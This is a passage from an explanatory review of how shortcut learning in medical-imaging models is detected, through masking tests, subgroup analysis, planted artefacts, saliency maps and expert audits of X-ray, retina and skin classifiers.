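A score near chance doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts either. Ferrer and colleagues warn that even if the silences carry no information about a speaker's group after noise reduction, the recording conditions may still affect the speech. For example, one group's microphone could muffle voices without adding noise to the silences.

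For images, Sourget and colleagues made five versions of a set of 93,203 PadChest X-rays. One was complete, two had the lungs blacked out, and two had everything except the lungs blacked out. In each pair, the mask followed the outline of the lungs in one version and a rectangle around them in the other, because an outline still reveals the lungs' shape. The team trained a separate set of networks on each version.

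The networks' AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, whichever version of the films they used. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested without the rectangle containing the lungs scored at least 0.74. These results show that clues exist outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on complete films uses them. The team therefore also took the networks trained on complete films and tested them on the altered films. For all five conditions, these networks did better on films without lungs than on films showing only lungs. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, their scores on the lungs alone were near or below chance. Part of that drop may have occurred because a mostly black film looks unlike the complete films used in training, but the films without lungs also looked unlike them.

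Hiding the lungs doesn't hide every legitimate sign. The heart remains visible when the cut follows the lungs' outline, and fluid can collect just outside that outline. The team therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read some of the images. In films with the lungs removed, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart. Networks trained on films without the lung rectangle also scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on X-rays from the NIH, so most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest.

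The same test gave no warning for photographs of the back of the eye. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 images labelled for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the disc with that of the cup, a hollow inside it.

| What the networks saw, in training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
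|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

A model that diagnoses glaucoma from the disc should behave this way. But when the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs alone, the AUROC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested. Disc size by itself, unlike the cup-to-disc ratio, is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do worse for some of them. The experiment enlarged the visible patch and not the disc itself, so the networks may have reacted partly to the extra ring of retina. Even so, a masking test can't detect a shortcut inside the region that doctors examine, and testing for this one required knowing which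 features of the disc indicate glaucoma.

### Comparing subgroups that an expert names

A model's average score can hide poor performance on the patients who most need it. The best-known example concerns chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let out the air of a pneumothorax. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible.

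The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

A clinician sees at once that the other 20% matter most, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and is usually out of danger. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and an alert could help doctors find it. An engineer without this knowledge might regard the gap as a weakness in a small minority of cases.

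Suppose there are 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and an engineer is choosing between two invented models.

| | Found among 800 with a drain | Found among 200 without | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 (90%) | 100 (50%) | 82% |
| Model B | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 80% |

Model A has the better overall sensitivity (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%), but it is the wrong choice because it misses half of the untreated patients. Model B finds 60 more of them. It also misses 80 more treated patients than Model A, but those patients already have their drains.

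The radiologist found this subgroup by studying the model's errors. Experts can also list important subgroups before seeing any results, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for a model that detects hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A list covers only what the expert thinks of in advance, whereas a review of errors can reveal unexpected subgroups but may miss rare ones. Either way, somebody has to label the subgroups, and results for small ones, such as the 38 subtle fractures in this case, are uncertain.

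*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the drain effect again in the NIH data and in CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, where performance fell when images with drains were removed. But a model can avoid the problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, tested a comprehensively trained network on several clinically meaningful subgroups of patients with a pneumothorax. The network's performance was statistically non-inferior in all of them, and its overall AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981.

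A performance gap between subgroups may also be caused by something other than the attribute that defines them. Earlier studies found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant gap of this kind in CheXpert, where the proportion of X-rays showing chest drains differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the data by drains, the gap was no longer significant. An engineer who compared only men and women might have tried to correct for sex instead of drains.

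One remedy is to sample the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Another is to analyse several attributes together, as *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* does for mammograms. In that analysis, missed abnormalities were significantly associated with architectural distortion, a visible disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, but not with breast density or race. An expert can suggest which attributes are likely to be correlated.

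### Naming a drain and labelling one

It took a radiologist to realise that drains mattered. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) tested whether people without medical training could find them on films. Two of the researchers, who had a background in data science, read guidelines and tutorials and then independently labelled 3,709 NIH films of pneumothorax. They kept the 3,543 on which both felt certain.

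The team trained a drain detector on these labels and tested it against a set of a radiologist's labels that the annotators had not seen. The best version had an AUROC of about 0.90. In PadChest, the annotators' drain labels also agreed substantially with the existing ones, which came from radiology reports (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For comparison, different sets of pneumonia labels for the NIH films, most of them from experts, agreed only slightly or not at all. A drain is a visible object, while pneumonia often can't be diagnosed from an X-ray alone.

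Experts can therefore often delegate the labelling once they have named the shortcut. Cheplygina and colleagues caution that their annotators worked hard to learn the task and that paid crowd workers might not. The annotators also agreed less well with existing labels on feeding and breathing tubes. The team considers labels from annotators like these useful for training a model, including training it to ignore drains, but not for claiming that one model is better than another.

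*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector trained on the drain labels from the original NIH set, which reached 100.0% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on a held-out test. Its creators then used it to label other X-ray collections, and acknowledge that nobody checked those labels by hand. That is a risk because every film in the original set showed a pneumothorax, so the held-out test gives little evidence of how well the detector works on films without one.

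Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a similar detector in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, using films from the NIH and PadChest. For the NIH films without a pneumothorax, they relied on automatic drain labels. They show three films with a visible drain that the detector had marked as having none. These were among five images that stood out, so they don't give an error rate. The detector also marked a drain in 46% of the films without a pneumothorax, a figure a radiologist would probably want to check.

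MedCLIP's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. But Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without a pneumothorax by drains, so within each group either every film had a drain or none did. A model that relied only on drains would have an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups, just as the hospital tag did within each of the two invented hospitals, and there would be no gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues seem to have compared both kinds of pneumothorax with the same negative films, so drains could raise the AUROC for the drained cases only. Engineers can therefore check whether a model uses drains by comparing the scores it gives to drained and undrained patients with the same diagnosis.

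Pedersen and colleagues also looked for where in the network shortcuts arise. They attached 17 linear probes, which are small classifiers, to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network, and measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predictions from 0.5. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had suggested that clues in one place, such as a coloured square, affect confidence in the later stages, while noise spread over the whole image affects it in the earlier ones. For pneumothorax in the NIH films, confidence rose only from the thirteenth stage, which fits a localised object like a drain. However, it rose for pneumothorax both with and without a drain, so the probes may have detected the disease itself. In PadChest, confidence rose early, which fits differences between scanners, but one of the two scanners supplied only four positive test cases.

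### Altering the suspected feature

Engineers can test a suspected feature by changing it, keeping everything else the same and measuring how the model's output changes. A large response is worrying if a doctor considers the change meaningless. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, with random patches as a control.

Engineers can also estimate how often the feature matters by editing many images, provided the edits are realistic. Replacing a drain with a black box, for example, would add an object that was absent from the training images. An expert can judge whether the edited film looks real and whether the edit accidentally changed a sign of disease.

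Another option is to alter the whole dataset and retrain the model. Liu and colleagues removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out their volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on silence, and from 97.2% to 82% on whole recordings. The same processing barely changed accuracy on whole Mandarin recordings, which went from 81% to 80.7%, so it probably didn't damage the speech. This suggests that about 15 points of the accuracy on whole Pitt recordings came from noise or volume.

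If the score doesn't fall, the conclusion is less clear. In TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma found that the most important features for identifying dysarthria were related to loudness, which depends partly on the distance to the microphone. After they equalised the loudness, the model scored 0.83, about the same as before, and relied on other features. Those might be real signs of dysarthria or another shortcut, and a speech therapist would be better placed to tell which.

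### Searching automatically

The remaining methods search for problems that nobody has fully specified. One is to group cases that the network represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this separately for each diagnosis, using k-means, a standard method that divides cases into a chosen number of clusters. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. If the radiologist had not already noticed the drains, the contrast between the clusters would have been a strong hint, but somebody would still have had to look at the films to see what distinguished the clusters.

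The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The model recognised metal implants more easily than other abnormalities, but implants appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, so comparing the clusters did not reveal this difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variations, such as differences in how a machine produced the image. Clusters based on a network's internal representation may therefore not separate cases by those variations, even when they cause errors.

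*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a tool for when somebody suspects that a model uses an attribute, such as the patient's sex, as a shortcut but can't see how the attribute appears in the image. OSCAR compares three models: the one under test, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained for the original task on data balanced by that attribute. It divides the images into regions, uses saliency maps to rank the regions by importance, and combines the rankings over the test set, so nobody has to judge the maps one at a time.

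Two models may emphasise the same region for a good reason, such as the lungs being in the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain before comparing the other two:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute),

where each e is the part of a model's ranking that remains after a linear regression on the balanced model's ranking. A value near 1 means that the tested model departs from the balanced one by emphasising the regions that reveal the attribute.

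Achara and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays from CheXpert and brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's research collection. In each dataset, they created a strong link between sex and the label. For example, the CheXpert training set had 4,975 X-rays of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 across the three datasets. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for CheXpert and became negative for the celebrity photographs.

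The measure therefore responded to shortcuts that the team had planted, which is weaker evidence that it works than finding an unknown shortcut would be. OSCAR also requires a label for the suspected attribute, enough data to train the balanced model, and images in which the same region shows roughly the same anatomy, so it might miss a drain that enters the chest at a different place in each patient.

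The same experiments show that a model can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. The team predicted the patient's sex from each CheXpert model's internal representation. For one type of network, the AUROC was 0.924 with the heavily biased model and 0.909 with the balanced one, although the balanced model performed much better on its worst group.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and evaluates 13 that need only a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. The package counts a shortcut as present when the embeddings contain more information about an attribute than the label explains. Given the evidence from OSCAR, this shows that a shortcut is possible, but not that the model uses it.

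Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 of the methods on artificial data in which they controlled the size of the effect. Three methods detected an effect even when there was none, and four never detected one because the artificial data lacked the information they needed. Only the other five gave results that depended on the data. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to detect an effect eliminated the false alarms, but in practice this meant that four of those five had to detect one.

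On real X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex in CheXpert, and five or six flagged it in MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection. Without the three methods that always raise an alarm, the counts were three to five of ten in CheXpert and two or three of ten in MIMIC-CXR. For any given model, exactly the same methods flagged age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences. They also tested photographs of celebrities for known links between gender and labels such as blond hair. An engineer could use the package to decide which attributes to investigate, but the number of methods that flag an attribute is a poor basis for rejecting a model.

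Automatic methods can also produce a striking result that people misread. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Sadeghsalehi (2025) trained networks to recognise disease from motion sensors on the head, lower back and both feet. The networks learned a weight for each sensor. For hip osteoarthritis, the right foot received 71.0% of the weight and the left foot 0.1%. For stroke, the figures were 77.4% and 0.0%. This is odd because a clinician would compare the two legs. Sadeghsalehi checked the dataset's original description and concluded that nearly all the patients were affected on the right side, 15 to 0 for osteoarthritis and 47 to 2 for stroke.

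The explanation is plausible, but the test sets contained only two patients with osteoarthritis and eight with stroke. The stroke figures also come from a column whose categories are right, left and ambidextrous. "Ambidextrous" normally describes hand preference, and most people are right-handed. If the column records handedness, it doesn't show which leg the stroke affected, and the reason the networks ignored the left foot is still unknown. One of the clinicians who collected the data could resolve this by explaining what the column means.

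## Having experts read explanations of an opaque model

The sensor weights in the gait study are a simple kind of explanation. For more complicated models, engineers use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a trained model's prediction, and show it to someone who knows the subject. If the explanation points to a hospital tag, a radiologist can say that tags have nothing to do with disease.

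This can fail because the explanation doesn't reveal the shortcut, or because the expert looks straight at the evidence and doesn't recognise it.

### What the expert sees

Suppose a network sorts X-rays of children's hands into age groups, and every training image of a child just before puberty had a hospital's initials pasted onto it. A radiologist wants to know why the network put a particular hand in the "pre-puberty" group.

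The simplest way to make a saliency map is to calculate how much slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the score for "pre-puberty". A variant called SmoothGrad does this for many noisy copies of the image and averages the results. If the map highlights the initials, the radiologist has a strong hint that the model is using them.

But a map doesn't show what mattered about the place it marks. If it highlights the wrist, the network may be responding to the development of the bones, as a radiologist would, or to how dark the film is there. The glaucoma networks that responded to the size of the visible disc would probably have produced reassuring maps, since eye doctors also look at the optic disc. Maps are also poor at showing properties of the whole image, such as its colour.

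A concept score measures whether something with a name, such as "hospital tag", pushes the model towards an answer. For the best-known method, TCAV, somebody first collects images with tags and images without. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal numbers, which gives a direction v that stands for "more tag-like". For each X-ray, the method calculates

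S = ∇F(h) · v,

where h is the network's internal representation of the X-ray and F(h) is the score for "pre-puberty". If S is positive, making the representation slightly more tag-like raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of X-rays for which S is positive, so a value near 0.5 means that tags have no consistent effect. The result is easy to read, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

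Influential training examples are the training images that would most change the model's error on a given X-ray if they were given more weight in training. If a radiologist is shown a row of these images and they all have initials in the corner, that is suspicious. But the images probably also all show hands of the same age, so the radiologist has to guess which shared property mattered.

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an image that changes the model's answer, like the edited X-rays in the COVID-19 study. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method for making counterfactual photographs of the retina. It makes a healthy eye look diseased by adding lesions typical of the disease, while keeping the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. The expert can therefore see what changed as well as where. However, the editing program may change several things at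 once, and it may be unable to make some edits.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

To find out whether such explanations reveal a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models using three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. They call the tag, stripes and blur "signals".

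They then checked that each model really relied on its signal by calculating a spurious score:

score = P(model answers j after the signal is added | model did not answer j before),

where j is the class that had the signal in training. If a network puts 200 untagged X-rays in other age groups, and pasting in the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

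Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of spurious and normal models in three ways. For saliency maps, they measured visual similarity, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four saliency methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
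| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of an image without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high value is good for the known-signal measure and bad for the other two. The maps therefore pointed to the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but not to the blur. (A table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values for the blur model, 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that the paper doesn't define, so the size of this difference is uncertain.)

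The cause-for-concern measure covers the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without one. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with only one model couldn't see that difference, and a map of an untagged hand has no tag to highlight.

Guided backpropagation, the fourth method, had the highest value on all three measures for the tag. Earlier research had found that maps of this type stay much the same whatever a network's later layers have learned. Such a method can produce a clear picture of the tag without revealing much about the model.

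False alarms were common with all four methods. On dog photographs with a tag, the maps of normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag, while those of models that used the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88. An expert who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a normal model.

Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the team tested for each by name. When the team tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for normal and spurious models did not differ significantly. Influential examples worked only if the person chose a test image containing the signal. They could also be falsely reassuring, because with a spurious model more of the top training examples came from the correct class.

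### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier with the help of explanations. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

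| What participants saw | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the signals did not clearly reject the spurious model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only participants shown concept scores rejected it, and only when the signal was visible.

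The explanations may have helped slightly when people didn't know what to look for. With saliency maps or concept scores, their median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. A one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who had been told about the signals but saw no explanations rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which makes no sense as a judgement of the models.

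The participants were not domain experts. Of the 200, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The study therefore doesn't measure how well a radiologist would audit an X-ray model. Everyone knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so the participants probably had trouble noticing the shortcut rather than judging its relevance. A radiologist who has read thousands of films might notice more.

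### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see in them. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell the remaining 30 of each apart by their explanations. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

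The scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. Saliency maps did best on one dataset, scoring at least 0.98 for every signal, and influential examples did best on the other. The saliency result also held for pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class, even though their maps showed nothing a person would find suspicious.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measures. They made ideal saliency maps and maps of pure noise for the same pictures. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for the ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the problem may depend on how researchers scale and draw the maps. The problem makes the numbers for the hand X-rays harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the ratings that people gave.

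This reply doesn't show that an expert could find the fault by reading a map. The classifier learned from 140 models labeled by whether they had the same fault it later had to detect. An expert auditing one X-ray model has no labeled collection to learn from. The result is more useful to researchers who want to design explanations that make the hidden information visible.

### Clinicians who see a biased model

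In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model's prediction, to establish how accurate they were on their own, and six with one. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

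Some predictions came from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model's predictions and explanations than on their own. Predictions from a biased model made them 11.3 points less accurate, and *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

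This is good evidence that a hospital can't rely on doctors to catch a faulty model by looking at its explanations while they treat patients. It is weaker evidence about audits, because the clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than looking for faults in a model, and each saw only six predictions. A shortcut is a pattern across many patients. If one explanation highlights an odd region, that could be a quirk of the image, and a clinician who sees only six has little chance of recognising a pattern.

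Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps, but the last improvement was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

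### Dermatologists who audit skin classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave experts a more suitable task in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Three of the researchers had worked on the COVID-19 X-ray study in which side markers were swapped. The team examined five programs that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the team built the fifth to imitate the winner of a public competition.

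For each program, the team trained a network to edit every photograph of skin into two versions, one that the program would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant. The team designed the training so that the network changed a feature only if the change moved the program's output in the intended direction. Comparing the two versions with each other rather than with the original also guarded against flaws that the editing introduced into both.

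Two dermatologists then independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version the program had classified as malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they could see. The team discarded edits that had failed or looked artificial, and combined the answers across thousands of images.

Much of what they found was reassuring. The most common difference for every program was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists treat as a warning sign. Four of the five programs treated it as one too. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, but its developers had never trained it on such images.

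The dermatologists also found that hair, grooves and pinkness in the skin around the lesion affected some programs. The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or in the camera's colour settings. The team tested the effect of pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. As the dermatologists' answers had indicated, DeepDerm, one of the academic programs, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. DeepDerm's output fell by up to 0.17 on its scale from 0 to 1.

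A saliency map would have been a poor way to discover this, because a pink tint has no location. An engineer comparing the edited images might also have noticed the tint, but would have had trouble judging the other differences. Hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. The established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma include neither feature. The dermatologists could explain why a program might use these features, but they couldn't settle whether it should use them.

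Some differences had more than one possible cause. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently made the programs more likely to answer "malignant". The editing network may have been imitating darker skin, dimmer light or a different camera setting, and the edited images don't show which. Any of them would be worrying, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a method that changes one attribute at a time, which should reduce this problem. A panel of experts from several disciplines then proposes hypotheses about each attribute, to be tested in later research.

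Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other programs were better at identifying melanoma.

In the audit, the dermatologists found features that nobody had listed in advance, which people had not been shown to do in the dog study or the vignette study. They were asked about the model instead of a patient, and they had thousands of examples and a written tally that could reveal a pattern. But nobody had planted a known fault in the programs, so the study doesn't show how many shortcuts two dermatologists would miss. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns peculiar to a machine, and that the method reveals little about objects that rarely appear in the photographs.

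### Letting an expert judge groups of explanations

Examining thousands of images takes a specialist a long time, and a small random sample may miss the problem. Suppose 60 of 3,000 photographs of melanoma contain a ruler, and the model uses the ruler to classify them. A dermatologist who looks at 50 random saliency maps will see one ruler on average, and has about a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98⁵⁰). If a program has already grouped the 60 photographs together, the dermatologist can open ten of them and see a ruler in each.

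The case for expert review is strongest when a computer compares the explanations and groups the images, so that the expert only has to say what the images in a group have in common. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of forming the groups in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. They calculate an explanation for every image with the same diagnosis, measure how much each pair of explanations differs, and plot the images as points on a plane, with similar explanations close together. A cluster far from the rest suggests that the model reaches its answer differently for those images. The expert then decides whether the model is using a shortcut or a legitimate but uncommon sign of disease.

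The team trained networks on photographs of skin, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some of the data already contained likely shortcuts, such as rulers beside malignant lesions and pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts. The team added others, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, and noise in one part of a heart recording.

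The groups revealed different things depending on what the team compared. When it compared saliency maps of melanoma images, the black circles formed a cluster because they were always in the same place. The rulers were scattered across the plot because their positions varied. They formed a cluster only when the team compared how much each of the network's internal features had contributed to the answer. The team could also group the internal features themselves, which revealed rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

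Every shortcut the team looked for showed up with at least one method. But the timestamps and the noise in heart recordings did not clearly stand out as unusual, because the model relied on them so often. The most widespread shortcut in a dataset may therefore look like the model's normal behaviour. Another method, which describes the model's typical ways of reaching each answer, can help in such cases.

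Once an expert has named a group, its images can be used to find more. The team calculated a direction for "ruler" in the network's internal numbers, much as TCAV does, and gave every other image a score:

s = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the network's internal representation of image x and h is the direction. Annotators can start with the highest scores, correct the labels, recalculate the direction and repeat. Among the highest-scoring images without a label for the artefact, the team found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

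The labels also helped correct the models. Pahde and colleagues put three of the planted artefacts into test images of every class, so that they no longer indicated the diagnosis. With the best correction method, accuracy on these images rose from 28% to 76% for skin, from 62% to 96% for the digestive tract and from 44% to 79% for chest X-rays. Accuracy on images without the artefact changed by at most one percentage point.

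These results show that grouping can reveal a shortcut and that acting on it helps, but not that a practising clinician would recognise one. The researchers had planted some of the artefacts and knew the others from earlier work, and they report no trial in which doctors examined the clusters without that knowledge. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant shortcuts in several models, leave others clean, and count how often dermatologists find the planted shortcuts and how often they report one that isn't there.

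### Questions for the expert and questions for an experiment

Coloured patches in skin photographs illustrate the limits of an expert's judgement. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examines a collection in which 8,973 of 19,298 benign images contained such a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. After looking at a few images, a dermatologist could explain that the patches are colour calibration charts and give no information about the lesion. If a saliency map highlighted one, the dermatologist would have reason to worry.

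A map that highlights a patch would not establish that the patch changed any diagnosis, especially given how often maps highlighted a tag that the model ignored. Nauta and colleagues therefore pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, after excluding those where the patch covered part of the lesion. The model then misdiagnosed significantly more of the cancers as benign. They also replaced the patches in benign images with generated skin, and planned to test separately, on images that had never contained a patch, whether the generated skin itself altered the predictions.

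An expert can identify a highlighted object, judge whether it has any bearing on the disease, and suggest what else it might indicate. Hair, for example, might indicate which part of the body is shown. Experts can also say what a group of images has in common and whether an edited image looks real. Engineers can use these answers to decide which experiment to run, but often could not supply them themselves.

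To find out whether the model uses the feature, how strongly, and for how many patients, engineers have to change the feature and measure the model's response, as the marker-swapping experiment did for COVID-19. An experiment is also needed when experts can see a difference but not its cause. For instance, researchers could photograph the same lesions under several lamps to separate skin tone from lighting.

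Engineers learn much less when the expert finds nothing wrong. The model may still rely on a shortcut, such as a blur that the maps don't show, a concept that nobody tested, or an object that wasn't in the images the expert happened to open.

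## Predictive features that experts cannot see or do not know

An expert can reject a hospital tag or a colour chart because both are visible and familiar, but some predictive features are neither. A radiologist may look at the right X-rays, know how staff took them, and still see nothing that corresponds to the model's answer. Experts can then easily mistake an artefact of data collection for a medical discovery, or dismiss a real sign of disease because no textbook mentions it.

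### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients reported, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUROC was 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other collections. Networks also recognised race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), neck X-rays (0.92) and mammograms (0.81).

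AuntMinnie's *Vision-language model exhibits bias reading chest x-rays* describes a later comparison in which a model and three board-certified radiologists tried to identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The model predicted age and race better than the radiologists did.

The networks might have been using something ordinary that differs between racial groups, such as body weight or disease. To check, the team gave simpler models only that information.

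| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Complete chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Complete mammogram | 0.81 |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The team capped the brightness of the films to remove the detail in the bones, and the AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.945 in another. But the team could not check whether some bone remained visible. By contrast, when the team trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, its AUROC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

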